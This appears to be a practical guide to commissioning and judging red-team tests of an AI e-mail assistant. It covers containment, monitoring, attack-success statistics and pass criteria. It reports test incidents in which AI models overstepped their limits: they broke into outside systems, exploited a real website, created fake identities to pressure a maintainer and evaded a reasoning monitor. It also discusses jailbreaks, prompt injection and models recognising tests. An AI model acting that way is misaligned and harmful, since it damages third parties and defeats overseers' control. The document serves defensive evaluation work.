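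In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found transcripts that its first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR's agreement to investigate the incidents lets its investigators follow leads, because it gives them transcripts from outside the period in which the incidents happened and allows Anthropic's staff to share confidential information with them.

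Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during Irregular's tests. In one test, a model exploited a basic flaw in a real website that had the same name as the fictional target, then operated the site with credentials it had found. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that Meta confirmed one of its models had behaved similarly. Meta promised a full retrospective.

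### How the companies explained them

Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It changed its view in September after further experiments, and now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic said it should not have relied on the models' own statements about their beliefs. It still thinks proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

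Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the shared name to an oversight by its staff, who had checked the name but missed the real website because it was little known. The company says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It also describes the disclosures as one underlying issue from a single evaluation scenario. That conflicts with Anthropic's account, in which the first three incidents each had a different fictional scenario.

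Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*) that several incidents with the same cause are still separate incidents. He also criticized the lack of dates and of named people responsible for the repairs, which leaves outsiders with nothing to check.

The accounts also differ on why the internet was available. OpenAI and Anthropic describe a misconfiguration. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* cites a source who said the test environments had internet access for realism, but that the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Both accounts could be true if Irregular's engineers intended a limited connection and the developers expected none. A sentence about internet access in a signed test plan could have exposed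 the disagreement.

### The incident at UK AISI

UK AISI's incident was different because its staff had opened the internet connection on purpose so that the AI agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. The agents went out of scope but did not escape the test environment, and EDRM (2026), an organization for specialists in electronic legal evidence, warns against confusing the two.

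The agents had to break into three connected simulated networks. Their instructions listed the networks they could attack and several systems they could not, but did not cover what they were allowed to do on the open internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs. While trying to get malicious code into a public software project, it created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, even though the test was meant to assess each agent separately.

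UK AISI attributes the misbehavior partly to the difficulty of the task and to faulty instructions that, in some runs, made it seem impossible within the permitted limits. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed. The institute also says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

The actions began on July 25. On July 28, general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute had no monitoring designed for the test itself. Such monitoring might have caught the behavior days earlier.

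### Checking containment

Anthropic now asks every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the rules in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Tests run without internet access by default, and the tester confirms the isolation before every evaluation. The tester also has the model try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second isolated environment. Someone must check that the task has a solution, because models facing an impossible task are more likely to look for one outside the test environment. Instructions must set limits, such as "You should not access the internet," instead of describing the environment, since the description may be wrong.

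The e-mail company can use a simpler version for the copy of the assistant that testers attack on days 8 to 12. Before the round starts, a tester should try to send mail from the copy to an outside address, open an outside web page and reach a customer's real files. All three attempts should fail. The tester records the results and repeats the checks after any change to the setup. Half a day of checks would cost $750 at the sample budget's daily rate. The checks need their own line in the contract because testers may skip them under time pressure, such as the 48 to 72 hours Irregular typically had to complete thousands of simulations.

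Fictional companies need domain names that nobody else can use. Internet standards reserve endings such as ".example" and ".test," so no real website can have them. If those endings would make the scenario too obviously fake, the testers can register an ordinary domain themselves. That is safer than Irregular's plan to recheck names before each run, because a check can miss an obscure website, as Irregular's first check did.

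Some tests need the web. The e-mail assistant searches it, and Irregular argues that attack scenarios become less realistic without internet access. The testers could put their hostile pages on a server they control and let the copy reach only that server. The black-box rounds use the live product, which nobody can isolate this way. In those rounds, the testers should attack only their own accounts, plant fake contracts as targets and send any stolen documents to their own mailboxes.

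### Watching the test as it happens

Reading a sample of the records afterward is a poor way to find rare incidents. Anthropic had mostly used automated reviews of samples. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six bad ones.

Irregular points out that live monitoring is also difficult, because the records of a hacking test are full of attacks the model is supposed to make. But a monitor can check the destination of each connection instead. If the copy of the e-mail assistant can contact only ten addresses, an attempt to reach an eleventh should end the run and alert a person, whatever the reason.

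A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic tested one kind of these monitors after the incidents, and it missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. The company's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behavior in tests.

Testers can't count on newer models to stay in bounds. In a simulated task that could be solved only by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models. UK AISI found the opposite trend in OpenAI's models. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software projects without authorization more often than earlier models did.

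### Telling the people affected

An organization hit by a test may not notice. On July 24, Anthropic identified the incidents covered in its first disclosure, and it sent notifications on July 27. By July 30 it had reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. On August 3, six days after detecting the other incident, UK AISI told OpenAI that its models had been involved. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI had briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and others on the first day.

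Irregular says it made sure affected parties were notified, but its account doesn't give dates. The Record reports that neither Irregular nor its customers have said publicly whether they told regulators.

If the testers, the e-mail company and its hosting provider each assume that another will notify the victims, nobody may do it. The contract should name one person to notify victims within 24 hours of discovery, even if the investigation isn't finished, and a deputy in case that person is away. It should also say who informs regulators, who preserves the records and who pays for repairs. For the e-mail assistant, the company is the natural choice to notify victims because it can identify the customers whose mail was exposed. The testers should be free to notify victims themselves if the company misses the deadline.

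### One contractor for several developers

Irregular's clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so a mistake in one contractor's environments affected three competing developers. A buyer comparing the three might have thought each had a separate outside test, when some of the tests shared the same setup and faults. The repairs also affect many customers at once. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), a person familiar with the matter said Irregular had cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new containment process.

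Sharing a contractor also has advantages. An experienced firm can run the same test on several models, which makes the results easier to compare, and it can use what it learns from one client's problem to protect the others. For example, Irregular contacted OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. Such warnings may conflict with the contractor's duty of confidentiality. Irregular delayed its own public report until its customers had commented.

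The customer should ask the e-mail company's testers which other products they test in the same environment, and whether each client has separate passwords and storage. The contract should let the testers warn their other clients immediately about a fault in shared equipment, without naming the e-mail company or describing flaws in its assistant. It should also require the testers to pass on warnings from those clients' tests.

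## Reading the results and deciding whether the product passes

Suppose nine of the testers' 600 attacks on the e-mail assistant work. All nine use web pages, and each makes the assistant put private text into a search query, but none makes it send mail. The company can truthfully say it stopped 98.5% of the attacks, while the customer sees nine leaks. They will keep arguing about whether the product passed unless they agreed before the test on what would count as a pass.

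### Rules to fix before the first attack

A success rule defines what an attack has to achieve and what evidence proves it. The assistant's reply is poor evidence. *GreyZone* (2026) points out, in discussing automated red-teaming services, that a reply that seems to comply doesn't establish that the action took place, and that a real effect may not appear in the reply. The assistant might write "I have forwarded the contract" without sending anything, or summarize a message normally after sending the contract to an attacker. Testers should therefore count what arrives in the test mailboxes.

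The rule should also cover what the user sees. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) calls an attack "covert" if it succeeds and leaves no trace in the agent's final response. This depends on whether the agent returns to the user's task after the attack and gives the answer the user expected. Testers should count covert and visible successes separately. The March 2026 competition usually counted only attacks that stayed hidden, so a rule that also counted visible ones could have produced higher rates from the same attempts.

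Severity is harder to agree on. A dispute about it helped take Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks in June 2026. Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* says the safeguards were supposed to block this type of use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls it a borderline case and says that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Both sides accepted that the bypass worked, but the industry had no agreed scale for how serious it was.

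Anthropic then published a draft scale that scores a bypass from 0 to 4 based on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily an attacker could find it. Scores depend on the tools available at the time. A bypass that revealed the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021 would have been severe, but the same bypass would score zero today because every scanner detects that flaw. By this reasoning, Amazon's finding would also score at or near zero, as Anthropic had argued from the start. Anthropic may be right, but a scale that one side writes after a dispute is unlikely to convince the other. The draft's rule that reviewers can raise a calculated score but never lower it is worth copying.

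For the e-mail assistant, a simple scale would do:

| Severity | Example | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | A stranger's e-mail makes the assistant send out a confidential contract, and the user notices nothing. | Fail until the company repairs it and a retest succeeds |
| Serious | The assistant leaks private text in a search query, or sends a contract but tells the user. | Fail until the company repairs it and a retest succeeds |
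| Moderate | The model obeys hidden instructions, but the outgoing filter blocks the message. | Pass with a deadline for repair, after testers try to combine the flaw with others |
| Minor | The assistant gives a strange reply that exposes and changes nothing. | Pass |

The pass criterion turns these ratings into a decision. The customer might require that the version on sale has no open critical or serious flaw, that testers try at least 300 new attacks on it and all of them fail, and that it still completes 190 of 200 ordinary tasks. Without the last condition, the company could pass by making the assistant ignore all mail from strangers.

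The parties should also agree on when the count can restart. If attacks succeed 1% of the time, a run of 300 attacks has about a 5% chance of containing no successes. A company that could start again after every run with a successful attack would need about 20 runs on average to get one without any, even if it fixed nothing. The report should therefore include every run.

### Comparing one success rate with another

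Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that differences in attack success rates often don't support conclusions about which product is more secure. For example, if attacks succeed 2% of the time against one assistant and 6% against another, a customer can't conclude from those rates alone that the first is three times as secure. They argue that a comparison is meaningful only if the tests aim to measure the same kind of thing and each measures it accurately. Published studies of AI attacks have made mistakes similar to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

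One study reported that its attack method succeeded 89% of the time against the model Llama 2, compared with 31% for an older method. But the older method got only one response to each harmful request, while the new one got 392 and selected the one that looked most harmful. If a single response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one in 392 is 98%, so repetition alone could explain the new method's higher success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues also asked a smaller Llama 2 model each of 160 requests 50 times, without any attack technique and with the randomness of its responses turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on that model, though it judged success slightly differently.

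The same problem affects figures that a buyer might see. Claude Opus 4.5's attack success rate in the March competition was 0.5%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports 4.7% for a single attack on a Gray Swan benchmark and 63% for 100 attempts. The competition counted every attempt by hundreds of people, including weak ones, while the benchmark used attacks described as "very strong." The rate also depends on the surface being attacked. According to VentureBeat, 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed, but a single attack through a graphical interface worked 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards.

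Errors in scoring can make equally secure products look different. A judge, who may be a person or another AI model, decides whether each attack worked. The reported rate is then:

reported rate = (share of real successes the judge catches × true rate) + (share of failures it miscounts × (1 − true rate))

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of attacks correctly on each. On the first system, it detects 76% of successful attacks and counts 16% of failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it detects 90% of successful attacks and counts 30% of failed ones as successes, so the measured rate is 60%.

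Failures miscounted as successes are a bigger problem when real successes are rare. If attacks on the e-mail assistant work 1% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of successes but counts 2% of failures as successes, it will report a success rate of 2.9%. About seven in ten of those reported successes will be false. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) dealt with this by having three judge models vote again on every apparent success. That removes false alarms but can't recover a real success that the first judge missed, so someone should also check a sample of the attacks judged to have failed.

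The attacks also have to aim at something harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests that one study had treated as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity. One was a clear violation, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A test of the e-mail assistant could make the same mistake by counting the disclosure of a customer's public job title as a leak.

A customer comparing two assistants should have the same testers run the same attacks on both, with the same number of tries, the same rule for counting a success, and each product's normal defenses on. Some decisions can be made without a success rate, because a single attack that gets an assistant to forward a confidential contract shows that the flaw exists.

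### What a clean result shows

When no attack succeeds, the measured rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. Suppose each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and no attempt affects another. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no successes. It is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

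| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance that an attacker with 100 tries succeeds at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 4.4% | 99% |
| 129 | 2.3% | 90% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

Even if all 300 attack attempts fail, the true success rate could still be near 1%, and at that rate an attacker with 100 tries would succeed at least once 63% of the time. If the true rate were 1% or more, all 300 attempts would fail no more than about 5% of the time. This is not the same as a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%.

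The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. If we treat each scenario as one independent attempt, attacks could still work in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios. That would be an excellent result for a browser agent, but well short of solving the problem.

The bound is weaker for each part of a test than for the whole. If the testers divide 600 clean attempts equally among incoming mail, attachments and web pages, each surface gets 200 attempts and a bound of 1.5%. A single success also raises the bound, from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so one success in 600 attempts allows a true rate of up to 0.8%.

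A customer can work backward from the risk it will accept. If an attacker with 100 tries should have at most a 5% chance of success, the true success rate per attempt must be no higher than about 0.05%. Supporting that claim takes roughly 5,840 test attempts without a success. At the sample budget's $67.50 per attempt, these would cost nearly $400,000, so software would have to make most of them.

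### Attackers who learn from failure

Real attackers adapt, but the arithmetic assumes that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes an adaptive automated attacker. In tests involving customer-management software, it succeeded about 37% of the time on its first round, over 85% within three rounds and nearly 100% after ten. Three independent rounds at 37% would have given only 75%.

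The testers should therefore count campaigns rather than attempts. Suppose they run ten campaigns against the e-mail assistant, each with 30 attempts in which they learn from every failure, and all ten campaigns fail. With ten trials, the upper bound on the chance that a similar campaign succeeds is about 26%, not the 1% that 300 independent trials would give.

Assuming that attempts are independent can also overstate an attacker's chance of success. If each attack on Claude Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time, but the benchmark recorded 63%. A likely reason is that some scenarios are easy to break and almost no attack works on others. In an extreme case, one attack in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. Someone who picks one at random and repeats it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, while someone who tries all 100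 is certain to succeed, even though the average success rate per attempt is 1% in both cases.

The bound also doesn't cover kinds of attack that the testers didn't try. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* found that the models almost completely resisted fixed methods of disguising a request, and that most of the remaining successful attacks were adaptive. A supplier could therefore get 300 clean results by sending 300 disguised versions of the same message.

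The testers' report should give the number of separate ideas and campaigns as well as the number of attempts, and show how success changed as they spent more time. If they found a working attack, they should run it many times and report its success rate separately, because an attack that works half the time is far more dangerous than the average for 600 attempts suggests.

### The 2025 agent competition and newer results

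An attack's success rate depends heavily on what testers count. Gray Swan and UK AISI held an earlier competition from March 8 to April 6, 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to violate their rules in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded. The paper also gives an average success rate of 12.7%, apparently counting user sessions instead of single attempts. For the e-mail assistant, the more relevant figure is the 27.1% success rate for instructions hidden in outside material, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

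The organizers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them on 19 models. With one query per forbidden behavior, the attacks succeeded on 20% to 60% of behaviors, depending on the model. With ten queries, they succeeded on nearly all behaviors for most models. These rates were high partly because the organizers had chosen attacks that already worked and counted a behavior as broken if any of the ten queries succeeded. The rates show what someone with a good collection of attacks could do, not how often a new attack would work.

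Newer models do much better on the same set. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports an attack success rate against Claude Mythos Preview of 0.1% for one attempt and close to zero for 100. TechFeed reports that by August 2026 a new benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks had replaced the old one because Claude models had nearly saturated it. On the new benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on this test.

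That is real progress, and the e-mail company would probably make its assistant safer by licensing one of these models. But Anthropic helped develop the new benchmark, which uses a fixed set of attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, also found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its security in data from the 2025 competition, so a customer shouldn't assume that a more capable model is more secure. The report attributes strong safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into them.

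### Passing a product that someone can break

The same report states that the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. If passing required that nobody could break the product, none of those systems would have passed.

Some products were much weaker than others, though. The institute compared two models released six months apart. For one, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that defeated its biological safeguards. Defeating the other model's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new attack. A model that is strong in one area may also be weak in another. In a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's red-team lead said that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about ten minutes on other harmful requests.

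Fable 5 may have been an exception when it came out. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, UK AISI and others spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still expects someone to find one eventually. It says it aims to make each bypass either narrow or very hard to develop, and to detect and shut down the attacks that succeed. A customer can judge the e-mail assistant similarly, by the effort needed to break it, the harm from a successful attack and the chance of catching the attacker.

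Testers can measure effort in hours or money. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested four models with 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 that experts had put together. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The random search found a universal jailbreak for every $58 spent on xAI's Grok 4.5 and every $278 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. For those two models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a limit, with no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000.

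That wording is much better than "secure," but the limit applies only to this kind of search. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, and they state that meeting their standard doesn't guarantee a secure model. UK AISI, which had far deeper access, found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its GPT-5.6 tests. A customer who saw only one of these results would misjudge how hard the model is to break.

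For the e-mail assistant, the customer should compare the effort the testers needed with the effort the attacker in the scope could make. If two skilled testers need 60 hours to find a working attack, a stranger with similar skills and a month to work could find it too. If the scope includes that stranger, the product fails, even though an amateur with a free afternoon would not find the attack.

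To measure the harm, testers should continue after the first success. An attack that can search ten years of mail and send all of it is much worse than one that forwards a single attachment.

Detection can matter as much as the success rate. Suppose each e-mail attack has a 1% chance of success, and each failure has a 10% chance of getting the sender permanently blocked. The sender's chance of succeeding before being blocked is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.099), or about 9%, compared with 63% for someone who gets 100 tries without being blocked. But an attacker who has ten addresses and switches to a new one after each block has a 62% chance, so blocking barely helps unless new addresses are hard to get or the company recognizes the same attacker.

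### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to review more than 2,700 records of its own tests. The review found no case in which a model reasoned openly about underperforming on purpose, but in a few cases models noticed the evaluation and acted differently. The institute says its monitor may miss some cases.

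If the e-mail assistant is more careful with obvious test messages than with real mail, a clean result will overstate its security. A mailbox with 12 messages, all from invented companies and all about one secret contract, doesn't look real. The testers should fill it with months of dull, plausible mail and hide the attacks there. If they can read the model's reasoning, they should also count the attempts in which it mentions a test, and report the attack success rate with and without them.

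A difference between the two rates would be a warning, but finding none would be inconclusive, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Models may also become less careful when they think they are being tested, as some did in Irregular's tests when they treated real systems as part of a simulation.

### Four levels of assurance

Two test reports with the same verdict can deserve different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade the evidence behind an audit's conclusions. The levels don't measure the system's safety, so a company can get a bad result at a high level.

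| Level | What the auditors can support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about one system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Best current practice, and the recommended baseline for advanced AI |
| AAL-2 | Conclusions about more of the company's risks, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
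| AAL-3 | Conclusions about the company's systems, processes and risks that take still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Conclusions strong enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels are meant for audits of leading AI developers, so they only loosely fit a 15-day test of an e-mail assistant. That test would be at AAL-1 at best, because the testers examine one product and rely on the company for its design documents and the test copy.

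### Repairs and retests

A company can repair a flaw so narrowly that only the reported attack stops working. To fix the nine leaks, it could block the web addresses that the testers used, or it could stop the assistant from putting text from private mail into search queries. Both repairs would stop the nine attacks, but only the second would also stop an attack that used a different address.

Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 shows three things to ask about a fix: which attacks it blocks, how it affects harmless requests, and who tested it. The company trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. This figure covers one technique, so it doesn't show how the classifier would handle a new variation. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the repair,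 so the public doesn't have to rely only on Anthropic for the comparison.

The people who found a flaw should help check the repair. They know which variations nearly worked and can tell quickly whether the company fixed the cause. But they may keep approaching the problem the same way, so a new tester should also look for other ways to trigger the flaw.

The number of times testers need to repeat an attack after a repair depends on how often it worked before. If it worked half the time, five failures in a row would happen by luck only about 3% of the time, even if the repair did nothing. If it worked once in 50 tries, the testers need about 150 failures in a row for similar confidence. They should therefore measure the attack's success rate before the company changes anything.

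A retest can also fail for practical reasons. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the final repair because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* also covers the episode. The e-mail company's contract should treat a repair that nobody could check as unfinished. Otherwise, the sales document may say "fixed after external testing," and readers will assume the testers confirmed the repair.

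After the retest, the company should add the successful attacks to a regression test that it runs on every new version. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes this practice. OpenAI checks the model against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and also runs new automated attacks.

An update can fix one weakness and make others worse. Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biological misuse among their expert-built combinations for Grok 4.3, and none for Grok 4.5. But in each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. A regression test limited to biology would have shown only the improvement.

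### What should void a pass

A pass applies to a particular combination of model, software and permissions. *OpenART* (2026) attacked 75 combinations of language models and agent software, including the coding agents OpenCode and Copilot CLI. The choice of model accounted for 73.6% of the variation in attack success rates, and the choice of agent software for 25.2%. With OpenCode, for example, the rate was 100% for GPT-5.5 and 62.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. The shares would probably differ for an e-mail product, but they are a reason to retest after changing the model or the agent software.

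Brundage and colleagues recommend combining occasional deep assessments with reviews after major events and continuous automated monitoring. The customer could put these rules for the e-mail assistant into the contract:

| Change | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces or retrains the model. | The pass ends. Testers attack every surface in the scope again. |
| The assistant gets a new tool, permission or source of outside text. | The pass ends for every route that uses it, including chains with older tools. |
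| The company changes the standing instructions, filter or monitoring. | The regression test runs before release, and any success suspends the pass. |
| Someone publishes an attack that works on similar products. | The company tries it within a week and gives the customer the result. |
| A real attack succeeds. | The pass ends until a tester has checked the repair. |
| Six months go by. | The pass expires, even if the product hasn't changed. |

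The company may not notice if its supplier updates a model without renaming it. It can reduce this risk by using a fixed model version where the supplier offers one and by running a small set of attacks every day. A sudden change in the results would be a reason to call the supplier.

The time limit is there because attackers improve. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models still struggled with realistic simulated networks that take many steps to break into. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that a year later, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest such network the institute had built. A stranger with $5,000 and one month may be able to do much more after a year, even if the e-mail assistant stays the same.

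### Two statements about the same test

Suppose the company repairs the search leak, releases version 4.2 and passes the retest. It also runs 5,000 automated copies of old attacks, all of which fail. Its marketing department could then write:

> Independent experts have verified the security of our e-mail assistant. In rigorous testing against real-world threats, it blocked more than 99.8% of attacks.

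The percentage is correct, since nine of the 5,900 attempts succeeded. The two testers made 600 attempts, the new tester made 300 and the software made 5,000. But the software's attempts were copies, so they add almost no information despite making up most of the total. The statement also combines results from two versions of the product and leaves out what the nine successful attempts did. Readers can't tell who the attackers were supposed to be or whether the result still applies.

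A defensible statement is longer:

> From November 2 to November 20, 2026, three testers attacked the e-mail assistant through incoming mail, attachments and web pages. The customer chose the testers, and the company could correct facts but not change the verdict. Two testers made 600 attempts on version 4.1. For part of the test, they could read the assistant's standing instructions and see the filter's verdicts. Nine attempts through web pages leaked private text in search queries, which we rated serious. No attempt made the assistant send mail that its user had not approved. The company repaired the leak in version 4.2. The same two testers tried 150 variations of the web attack on it, and all failed. The third tester, who had an ordinary customer account, made 300 new attempts, of which software generated 240. None leaked private text or sent unapproved mail. The assistant completed 194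 of 200 ordinary tasks. If the 300 attempts were independent, similar attacks could still succeed up to about 1% of the time, or 3% on any one surface. An attacker who adapts over several weeks may do better. We did not test calendar invitations, memory, linked accounts or the internals of the licensed model. Version 4.2 meets the criterion agreed on October 26, 2026. This statement expires on May 20, 2027, or earlier if the company changes the model, the assistant's permissions or its defenses without the agreed retest.

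If the company worries that a competitor's shorter claim will look better, it can put a summary in the sales document, such as "Version 4.2 passed a 15-day external test of three attack routes in November 2026," as long as the summary links to the full statement.

The customer still has to decide where to use the product. A 3% limit for each surface may be acceptable for a sales team's mailbox, where most messages would do little harm if they leaked. For a merger lawyer's mailbox, the customer could require approval before the product sends a message, or pay for a longer test first.
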